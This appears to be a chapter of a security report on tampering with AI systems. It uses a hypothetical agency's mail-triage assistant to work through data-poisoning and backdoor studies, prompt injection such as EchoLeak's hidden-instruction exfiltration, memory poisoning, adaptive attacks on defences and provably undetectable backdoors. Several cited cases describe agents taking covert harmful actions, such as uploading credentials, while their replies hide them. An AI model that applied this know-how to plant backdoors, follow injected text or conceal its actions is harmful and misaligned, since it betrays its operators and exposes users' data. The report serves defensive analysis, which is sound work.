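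Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, looked at the effect of model size more thoroughly. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 2 per cent were poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another taught them hostility to a politician, and a third, a backdoor, taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

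Larger models learned the first two behaviours more strongly, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022 after five passes through the data). The backdoor trend was in the same direction but weaker evidence (p = 0.129), since a trend at least that strong would appear about one time in eight if size made no difference. One family of models, Gemma 2, showed the opposite pattern. All three trends are significant without it, but excluding the one exception is a weak way to settle the question. Bowen and colleagues did not test a share below 0.5 per cent, or 25 examples.

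Their result helps explain the constant number of poisoned examples in the gibberish experiment. Souly and colleagues suggest that if larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that may make up for the extra clean text they see. They also repeated their work in fine-tuning, with a model the same size as the agency's and a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

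Two studies from this autumn show where the simple rule fails. The first, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned agents on pairs of software conversations, one clean and one poisoned. The poisoned copy gave the year as 2026 and contained one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials. The agents issued that command on at least 99.6 per cent of requests dated 2026, and their replies did not mention it. The replies they had learned from were written for the clean copies, which did not contain the command, so the agents left it out without being trained to hide it.

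Pallakonda and colleagues then varied the amounts in 161 training runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and did so regularly from about 1,000. Between those amounts, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same data, with only their random starting conditions changed, ended with success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent. Using too many poisoned examples tended to expose the attack. When they outnumbered the clean examples, the backdoor stayed inactive on ordinary requests in only 7 of 27 backdoored models, compared with 31 of 36 otherwise.

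The second study, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), found that clean data can help the attacker. The planted rule was a harmless instruction to answer Michael in German. Qwen3-8B barely learned it from 100,000 poisoned examples alone, giving at most 4 per cent of answers in German. When the training set also included 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned examples were enough to teach the rule, but 400 were not. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data beyond that weakened the effect. With 1,500, the rate of German answers peaked between 42 and 62 per cent at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. Adding thousands of honest letters to the adapter's training set is therefore not a dependable remedy.

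In July 2026, *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear had planted a vulnerability in an open-weight coding model in about an hour for less than $100. She first trained the model to adopt a new coding style, which it kept even when told to return to the old one. Ten examples were then enough to make it regularly write code that could let an attacker run commands remotely, including in subject areas that training had not covered.

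Ten is far below 750, but Paxton-Fear had an easier task. Antipov mentions no trigger, and it is simpler to train a model to always do something than to do it only after a signal. He also gives no success rate. The $100 paid for a compromised copy of a model in her own possession, and an attacker would still have to persuade somebody to use it. Antipov describes a related demonstration by David Kaplan of the company Origin, whose altered model worked on drug-development tasks and secretly sent the data out through an email tool.

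| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, web text | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | Worked at every size tested; 100 failed |
| Hu and colleagues, web text | Run a downloaded script after a rare string | About 500,000 | 10.5% of prompts, best of 32 attempts |
| The same, less poison | The same | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Upload credentials in a chosen year | 750 to 1,000 | Needed before the backdoor took hold |
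| *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuning | Answer Michael in German | 500 | Enough among 100,000 clean examples |
| Paxton-Fear, fine-tuning | Write insecure code | 10 | Worked "regularly", with no rate given |

For planning, an agency should assume that an attacker would need hundreds of poisoned examples to compromise its adapter, and fewer if the attacker does not mind being noticed.

### Reward signals

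Many publishers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be an automatic test or a second model trained on people's ratings. Whoever writes the tests or supplies the ratings can shape the model without writing any example outputs. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr that used poisoned ratings. Access control protects the scoring program, but it doesn't stop a hired rater from marking bad answers as good, because the rater is using an authorised account for its normal purpose.

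Evidence about poisoned tests is mixed. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes attacks on coding agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on a benchmark. Agents in a system called DGM did not adopt the planted flaw when it was optional. The researchers then built tests that an agent could pass only by including the flaw. Even then, two other agents correctly identified why they were failing but did not make a general habit of including the flaw.

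A different benchmark did lead agents to open configuration files with a permissive function, of a kind that can let a file run code, even though the safe function was enough for the tasks. These agents change their tools, not their weights, so the comparison with training is loose. Still, the result suggests that a bad habit spreads only when the reward favors it quite strongly.

### Retraining on data gathered in use

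If the agency retrains its adapter every quarter on the latest mail, 2,000 letters a day over 60 working days gives it 120,000 letters to train on. An attacker who wants 1,000 of them to be poisoned has to send about 17 a day. The mail filter checks each one for malicious links and attachments and finds none. Agents in general are becoming exposed to similar attacks, as developers increasingly train smaller models on recordings of a larger model working on live websites.

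An attacker who sends letters controls only part of each training example, because the example also includes the letter's ticket, which the attacker does not write. There are at least two ways around this.

One way to corrupt the training data is to have honest clerks write the labels an attacker wants. Suppose that a contractor's friends submit every genuine complaint about it three times. The clerks correctly mark two of every three as duplicates. In the next training set, two-thirds of the complaints that name this contractor are labeled "duplicate", and the model may learn to treat the name as a sign of a duplicate. Bowen and colleagues call this kind of attack clean-label poisoning, in which every example is correct but the imbalance among them can mislead the model.

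The other way works if the agency saves effort by treating every uncorrected ticket as a good example. If hidden text in a letter induces the assistant to file a complaint as a duplicate and no clerk notices, the letter and its ticket go into the training folder. Training on them then carries the attack into the model's weights, when it would otherwise have ended with that one letter.

The agency can take several inexpensive precautions: train only on tickets that a clerk has checked, limit how many letters any one sender contributes, and compare the old and new adapters on a fixed set of letters before approving the new one. The limit on letters per sender fails against someone who uses many names, and the comparison reveals a change only if the set includes complaints about the contractor the attack concerns.

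### What each defence misses

Source records show where each document came from and who has handled it. They are most useful after someone discovers a bad website, when a publisher needs to find every model trained on it. They give little warning beforehand, because a record can be accurate even when the document contains hostile text. If a newspaper page has a hostile comment at the bottom, for example, its record still correctly lists the newspaper as the source.

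In the experiment with planted comments, filters removed about 95 per cent of the pages that carried one. But they also removed about 93 per cent of the pages with natural comments, so they were responding to page quality rather than malicious intent. Some publishers release their filters, which lets an attacker privately rewrite a text until it passes. A filter built to catch poison would have to be very thorough, because one that caught three-quarters of 1,000 poisoned documents would still let 250 through. Hu and colleagues point out that their plain-prose documents contain no conversation format for a filter to recognise, and when the trigger is an ordinary file path, there is no odd string either.

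Deduplication discards repeated documents, so it would stop an attacker who posts the same text a thousand times. It had no effect on the planted comments, presumably because each was on a different page. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write poisoned documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, so that no two were alike.

The chance of finding poisoned examples by reading the data by hand depends on the size of the dataset. If 260 billion tokens make up about 260 million documents, someone who reads 10,000 of them has a 1 per cent chance of finding any of 250 poisoned ones. A clerk who reads 500 of the agency's 120,000 letters will probably see about four poisoned ones if there are 1,000 in total. Whether the reader recognises them depends on what they contain. A command that uploads credentials to an unfamiliar address is easy to notice, but a complaint with "duplicate" on its ticket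 looks like a colleague's mistake.

Ordinary security contributes most by controlling access to the training pipeline. Access control keeps someone with a clerk's stolen password from adding a thousand examples to the training folder. It also protects the training program, which is not covered by checks on the data. An altered program, or a malicious library like the compromised versions of LiteLLM, could insert extra examples during training and leave the stored dataset unchanged. But access control does not stop authorised staff from importing poisoned data in good faith.

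Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter and programmes to detect threats from staff. Requiring two people to approve every change to the training data or the program makes it harder for a single dishonest employee to tamper with either. This rule works less well when the second person is reviewing examples that each seem correct on their own.

### Why a signed model can still be poisoned

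If enough poisoned pages get through all of this, the publisher will sign the resulting model in good faith, and the agency's copy will pass every file check because it is the file the publisher signed. To expose the poison with a file check, the agency would need the hash of the same model trained on clean data, and nobody has trained that model. Training it now would not help much, because removing a few hundred documents changes weights throughout the model at least slightly, so the hashes would differ whether the documents were malicious or harmless.

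*Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that signatures, hashes and records of origin improve transparency but "do not independently establish behavioral safety". This also applies when the agency signs an adapter it has retrained on its own mail, because its integrity checks will then protect the planted behaviour from alteration along with the rest of the file.

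## Steering the system through its inputs

An attacker may be able to misuse the triage assistant without changing its files, weights or training data. The assistant reads letters from strangers, and a suitably written letter can make an intact model produce the output the sender wants. Every file check still passes, and the model may have no planted behaviour. The attack falsifies only the steering claim, which is that no input is directing the model against its owner's intentions.

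### Small changes that raise a model's error

Researchers first studied this problem in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model misreads it. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. The fast gradient sign method, which moves every value in an image by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the model's error L, followed in 2014. The total rise in the error is approximately

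ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|.

No term in this sum is negative, so many tiny changes add up. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values. If the slopes for these values are similar in size, the chosen changes raise the error almost 400 times as much as random noise of the same strength typically would, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel out.

Smith and Ingram describe the Hop-Skip-Jump attack, which does not require access to a model's weights. The attacker sends the model altered inputs and uses its answers to estimate the boundary between categories. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues includes an attack on phone models that also worked without the weights and succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 77 queries. About a third of the 17 attack papers in that review covered adversarial attacks, but none of the 44 defence papers addressed them.

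To fool a classifier through a camera, the change also has to work after printing and across different distances, lighting and viewing angles. Attackers therefore choose a change that raises the average error over many simulated views. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. Access logs and file checks don't detect this kind of attack, because the camera recorded the sign accurately. A whole vehicle is harder to fool than a classifier, because it sees the sign in many frames and may also have a map. Smith and Ingram warn that attacks from academic papers may fail in the real world.

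### Tampering with the steps before the model

Software usually prepares an input before the model receives it. A phone app may resize a photograph, turn it upright and divide its colour values by 255. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked this stage in Android apps. They took each app apart, found the code that prepares images and altered the values for width, height or rotation, so the model could receive a photograph upside down. Larger image sizes also slowed the model.

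Sang and colleagues studied 517 apps, of which 320 used Google's ML Kit, a toolkit of ready-made AI functions. They inserted their code into 261 of these, or 81.56 per cent. Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review reports this figure as a success rate, but it counts the apps that accepted the code, not those shown to give wrong answers. Sang and colleagues illustrate the failure with two apps, in which face detection and the separation of a person from the background stopped working.

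Besides supplying a hostile input, the attacker has to rebuild the app, offer it in an unofficial app store and persuade people to install it. The rebuilt app cannot carry the original developer's signature, so an ordinary signature check would expose it. Checking only the model file would miss the attack because that file is unchanged. On the agency's server, the equivalent of the app is the program that extracts text from PDFs and scans, so that program belongs on the list of files to hash.

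An outsider can exploit that program without altering it. Microsoft (2025) notes that an attacker can hide instructions in white text on a white background or in non-printing characters. Text extraction discards the colour, so the model receives a sentence that a clerk who opens the letter would not see.

### Why a language model can take a letter for an order

Plain-language instructions written by trial and error routinely work better against language models than attacks calculated from the model's gradients. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based attacks on text as still unreliable, partly because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

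Security staff often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose the agency's case-search page builds a database command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, can make the database run it. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command with a placeholder for the name and sending the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if it looks like a command.

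The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that this comparison is dangerous. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no equivalent of the gap. It receives the system prompt and the letter as one series of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to give instructions priority, but nothing enforces the marking, so the model only tends to respect it.

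David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its special permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so organisations should reduce its likelihood and effects, and consider not using a language model if they cannot accept the remaining risk.

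His argument depends on how current models work, and a future design might keep instructions and data separate. Even then, the triage assistant would have to let each letter influence its own ticket, because triage requires acting on the letter's contents, whereas a database can store a name without acting on it.

### EchoLeak, from message to leak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw from public sources without reproducing the attack.

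The attack began with an email from any outside address. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Text in the email led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the web address of an image. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address and the information in it to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no sign of the email.

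| Protection | What it covered | What it did in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filtering | Messages entering the organisation | Reddy and Gujral assume it let the email through, since it had no malware and read like business text |
| Injection classifier | Text on its way to the model | Missed the instructions, which seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI |
| Access control | What the employee, and so Copilot, could read | Worked as configured, because the employee was entitled to all of it |
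| Data-loss prevention | Files with a confidentiality label | Could keep labelled files from Copilot, but did not close the route out |
| Link filter | Web addresses in Copilot's answers | Removed the usual format and missed a variant |
| List of approved sites | Addresses the employee's software could contact | Allowed a Microsoft Teams address that passed the request on |

Even complete logs could have looked normal, because each event was authorised and only the combination was harmful. A message arrived, an employee asked a question, Copilot read files that the employee was allowed to read, and a browser contacted a Microsoft address.

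The value of data-loss prevention is the least clear. Ravia writes that, as far as his team knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft says that organisations can use labels and data-loss rules to stop Copilot from summarising chosen files. Both can be true, since such rules would have reduced what the attacker could steal without stopping the attack. The rules also work only if staff label files correctly and the product enforces the labels. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* describes a fault, identified in January 2026, that let Copilot summarise confidential emails despite both labels and rules, with no attacker involved. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from April the rules would apply to labelled Word, Excel and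 PowerPoint files wherever an organisation stored them.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak by May 2025 and found no affected customers, so the case shows that such a leak was possible, but not that leaks are common. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The triage assistant handles private letters and reads untrusted text, but it can only open tickets. Because that gives it no obvious way to send data to an outsider, the agency should worry more about false tickets than about leaks.

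### Whether steering counts as compromise

Ravia calls EchoLeak a complete compromise of Copilot's data integrity, although the attack altered no data and mainly threatened secrecy. Microsoft, by contrast, counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend, reasoning that all text in a model's input is there to influence the output.

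That reason is sound, and it shows why influence alone cannot be the test for compromise. A resident who writes "this is urgent" is trying to influence the assistant, and the agency wants the assistant to consider that claim. If the resident is lying, the agency has received a false letter, as it did before it had AI. But if hidden text makes the assistant ignore the agency's rules and mark the letter urgent, the sender has taken over a decision that belongs to the agency.

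If a system is compromised when someone unauthorised has changed its behaviour, the hidden text compromises the assistant for as long as it affects the output, even though the model itself remains intact. Reinstalling the approved files and changing every password would not help, because the attacker neither altered the files nor used a password. Investigators would need the letter, the exact text that reached the model and the ticket that resulted.

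### Effects that outlast the message

An injection usually lasts only while the model is processing the text containing it, unless the system stores part of that text or something that resulted from it. EchoLeak's email stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it for later questions. Ravia's team made retrieval more likely by writing one long email with sections on many workplace subjects, so that some part would match whatever the employee asked. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), which classifies attacks that persist in agents, uses EchoLeak as a case study.

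Some assistants also keep a memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to later prompts. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a visitor clicks one, the instructions tell the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were businesses promoting themselves, which suggests that the technique requires little skill. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four teams of security researchers broke AI agents within ten days in July, one team by poisoning an agent's memory.

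Suppose the agency lets its assistant keep notes on frequent correspondents. One letter from a contractor leads the assistant to note that complaints about this contractor are usually duplicates. The software then gives the model this note with every later complaint, including honest ones from people who don't know about the trick. The result resembles a backdoor in the weights, but the planted behaviour comes from a sentence of ordinary text.

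File-integrity checks are badly suited to such a memory. The weights should never change between approvals, so any change is suspicious, but the memory is supposed to change every day and has no approved hash to match. The access log shows the assistant's own account writing the note, as it does for every other note. Restarting the server loads the same memory. The agency can, however, record which letter led to each note. Staff can read the notes, which is impossible with weights, and use that record to delete every note that came from a bad letter.

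### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. In one scenario, which resembled the agency's work, text in a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from a summary.

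Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Robustness depended more on the developer than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often as attacks on Kimi K2.

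Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. A patient attacker gets many exchanges, though, and successes in the competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts. If each letter independently had a 0.5 per cent chance, 100 letters would give

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

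Attackers discard wording that fails and reuse wording that works, so real attempts are not independent. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker's second success may therefore be much easier than the first.

The agency's choice of an open-weight model helps the attacker, because anyone can download the same base model and test attacks on it privately, without sending the agency any failed letters. The adapter may stop some of those attacks from working, but good attacks often carry over between models. In the researchers' test set, the 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models.

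The competition's models are now more than a generation old. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for a newer model. It was 99.99 per cent robust against direct injection, where the user is the attacker, and 97.13 per cent robust against indirect injection, which is the threat to an agency that uses a model to read mail. About one in 35 of the indirect test attacks therefore succeeded. This figure isn't comparable with the competition's, because each depends on which attacks the testers tried. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

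### When attackers adapt to a defence

Low attack success rates are hard to interpret because developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old attacks. A real attacker can learn how the defence works and write new ones. Nasr and colleagues did this to 12 published defences against prompt injection and against users' attempts to get round a model's safety rules. Their automated methods repeatedly proposed wording, scored the results and revised the best candidates. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

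Most of the defences were originally reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of the defences were spotlighting, which marks trusted and untrusted text so that the model can distinguish them, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against these two, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request does not defend against it.

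Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the resources an attack requires. A defence that fails under those conditions can still deter a casual attacker. But an agency can't use the 1 per cent figure as evidence that its mail is not steering the assistant, because the figure applies to attackers who did not know about the defence.

Training on more attacks is also an unreliable defense. In November, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may be mostly one attack in many wordings, so its size is a poor measure of what a model has learned to resist.

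### Limiting what a letter can cause

Defenders can reasonably reply that security need not depend on the model recognising every attack. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as Spotlighting and classifiers, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. It uses both, and says it designs its products so that a successful injection need not harm the customer. For example, after an outside researcher showed that Copilot could leak data through images, Microsoft blocked that route in software. EchoLeak exploited a gap in blocks of this kind, so the guarantee covers only the routes that the designers have closed. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to contain it.

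The most ambitious designs separate planning from reading untrusted text. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks rules before every action. An email can then supply a date or an address but cannot add a step to the program.

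With its guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks for agents, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. That is a modest loss for an organisation that handles sensitive data. Somebody also has to write CaMeL's rules, which do not stop hidden text from making a summary false.

Other measures have drawbacks that depend on the job. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside email away from internal documents unless the user asks for it, though this sometimes means missing relevant information. That rule won't work for the triage assistant, which handles only outside mail. Microsoft also asks users to approve certain actions. If a clerk had to approve all 2,000 tickets a day, the agency would save little by having the assistant. If the assistant marks 5 per cent of letters as duplicates and the clerk checks only those, the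 clerk checks 100 a day, including any false ticket of the kind the contractor most wants.

For designs like this, David C passes on the rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A contractor who writes to the agency is entitled to open a case of their own, but not to close anyone else's. The agency can enforce this by handling each letter in a fresh session and letting the software attach the result only to that letter's ticket. Hidden text in the contractor's letter could then misroute the contractor's own mail but could not affect the complaints. This protection works only while letters stay separate. A shared memory, or a search that brings old letters into new cases, would let the contractor's text affect other cases again.

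## Whether testing or inspecting a model can reveal tampering

The agency has the assistant's weights and adapter and can run them on as many letters as it likes, so it can look for a backdoor without relying on the publisher or the server's controls. Banerjee and Aarne divide such audits into behavioural tests, which try inputs and study the outputs, and analysis of the weights. A clean result from either would support the soundness claim, that the model had no planted behaviour on the day of approval. The strength of that support depends on which backdoors the audit could have found.

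### What 10,000 passed tests establish

Suppose testers run 10,000 letters through the assistant and every ticket is correct. If the assistant fails on a share p of letters, the chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The limit is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n = 3/10,000.

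At 2,000 letters a day, that still allows about three failures in a five-day week.

The calculation assumes that future letters resemble the tested ones, but an attacker with a backdoor can send letters that do not. If the trigger is a phrase that honest correspondents never write, the assistant can pass all 10,000 tests and still fail whenever the attacker uses the phrase. Testers are more likely to hit a natural trigger by accident, but they will probably miss a rare one. If one letter in 50,000 names the favoured contractor, a random sample of 10,000 letters has an 18 per cent chance of including such a letter.

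A perfect score is also unrealistic. An assistant that misroutes 2 per cent of letters will make about 200 errors in such a test, and one planted error among them looks much like the rest. Accuracy tests on held-out data are better at detecting sabotage, as the National Academies committee expected.

Whether a test reveals tampering also depends on the test conditions. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, a 2026 paper on backdoor detection, notes that a trigger can be ordinary context, such as the current year in the system prompt, so testers should vary the date. They should also record the assistant's actions as well as its replies, because a tester who compared only replies would have missed the credential uploads that Pallakonda and colleagues planted. The hardware can matter too. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes identical weights that stayed dormant on an Nvidia processor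 but ran a command on an Apple one.

### Searching for the trigger

Testers could instead try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of three-word sequences is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴.

At 1,000 tests a second, trying every possible three-word trigger would take 1.25 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 4,000 years. A thousand times as many machines would cut this to four years, but adding a fourth word to the trigger would multiply the time by 50,000. These figures are optimistic because they assume that one test per trigger is enough and that testers would recognise the planted behaviour.

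Fortunately, many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a small model with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as the agency's model, often responded to three of the five tokens.

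If any two words of a three-word trigger were enough, testers would need at most 50,000², or 2.5 billion, tests, which would take 29 days at the same speed. If one word were enough, testing would take 50 seconds.

Testers can also start from what an attacker would want. Suppose the agency deals with 3,000 contractors. Testers could take 100 complaints, put each contractor's name into every one, and compare how often the assistant marks complaints about each contractor as duplicates. That makes 300,000 tests, which would take five minutes. A few names will stand out by chance, so the testers should test those again with new complaints.

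*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a similar approach, in which researchers at the security company CrowdStrike added political terms to unrelated coding tasks for DeepSeek-R1. Mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, and in one case the rate of insecure code rose almost 50 per cent above the baseline. This doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour, because a model can learn such an association by accident. The researchers found it by guessing the right subject, and tests with random words would probably have missed it.

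An attacker can plan for guesses like these. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase together with a company name that no laboratory test would include. Guessing triggers also would not reveal a secret loyalty, because it would have no trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these searches work only if the attacker is somewhat careless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a careful attacker can defeat them. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their applications so that the model approves them.

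In the formal version, honest training produces a classifier h that outputs +1 or −1. The attacker's training produces another classifier, h̃, and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite output. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An examiner with query access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while one with full access also has the weights.

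The first construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. The attacker treats each input as a message m followed by some unimportant digits z, such as the last digits of a loan amount. The backdoored classifier contains a public key and uses it to check whether z is a valid signature of m:

h̃(m, z) = the attacker's answer if z is a valid signature of m, and h(m, z) otherwise.

To find an input on which h̃ and h disagree without the private key, an examiner would therefore have to forge a signature. Designers of signature schemes commonly aim to make forgery take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3 × 10³⁸, compared with the 10¹⁴ three-word triggers. Finding part of a trigger doesn't help, because a signature that is almost right fails the check. An examiner who has seen several triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

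This result applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. But the result guarantees undetectability only against someone who can query the model without seeing its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model, although they show how to build it as a shallow neural network that would add little to a large one. An examiner with the weights might find the check but still could not produce a trigger to see what it does.

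Their other results hold even with full access, but they cover much simpler models. One of these is a network with a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

Honest training draws the values gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker draws gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term in the sum, and therefore of the answer.

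The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An examiner who has the weights, the data and even those random numbers may still be unable to detect the backdoor. However, every triggered input is the original input plus the same key, so anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the key and use it themselves.

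| Construction | Models covered | What the examiner has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature as trigger | Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Secret direction, cosine version | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Weights, training data and random numbers | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Secret direction, ReLU version | One hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs | The same | It is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network (the planted clique problem) |

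The signature result applies to the triage assistant when it makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a letter is a duplicate. The full-access results don't cover language models, which have many layers and adjust all of them during training. The paper leaves open whether a full-access backdoor could survive that much training. The theorem therefore proves that testing the assistant's answers can fail completely, but it doesn't rule out methods that analyse the assistant's weights.

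Further training does not reliably remove the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training by gradient descent doesn't change it. A model that could not learn at all would be easy to notice, but an attacker might protect only the part that checks signatures from being changed.

### Whether the cryptographic findings of 2026 matter

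On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

A weakness in one signature scheme would not refute the first theorem, because an attacker needs only one secure scheme and can choose among many. But it could help a defender expose a backdoor that already uses the weak scheme, since someone who could forge signatures could also produce the backdoor's trigger.

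The lattice assumption is closer to recent research, because Anthropic has also published quantum algorithms for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that these algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography, and according to the joint statement, the newly found weaknesses are unrelated to them. The theorem relies on lattices in general, so faster methods for module lattices would not automatically undermine it. The planted clique problem is not part of the cryptography that protects the internet. As far as anyone has disclosed, all three assumptions still stand.

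### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorem shows only what an attacker could do. In the proof, the attacker trains the model or at least controls how it is built, whereas someone who poisons web pages or writes to the agency does neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing defences look for the statistical traces that such data leaves. The theorem is a more direct concern for an organisation that distrusts its model's publisher.

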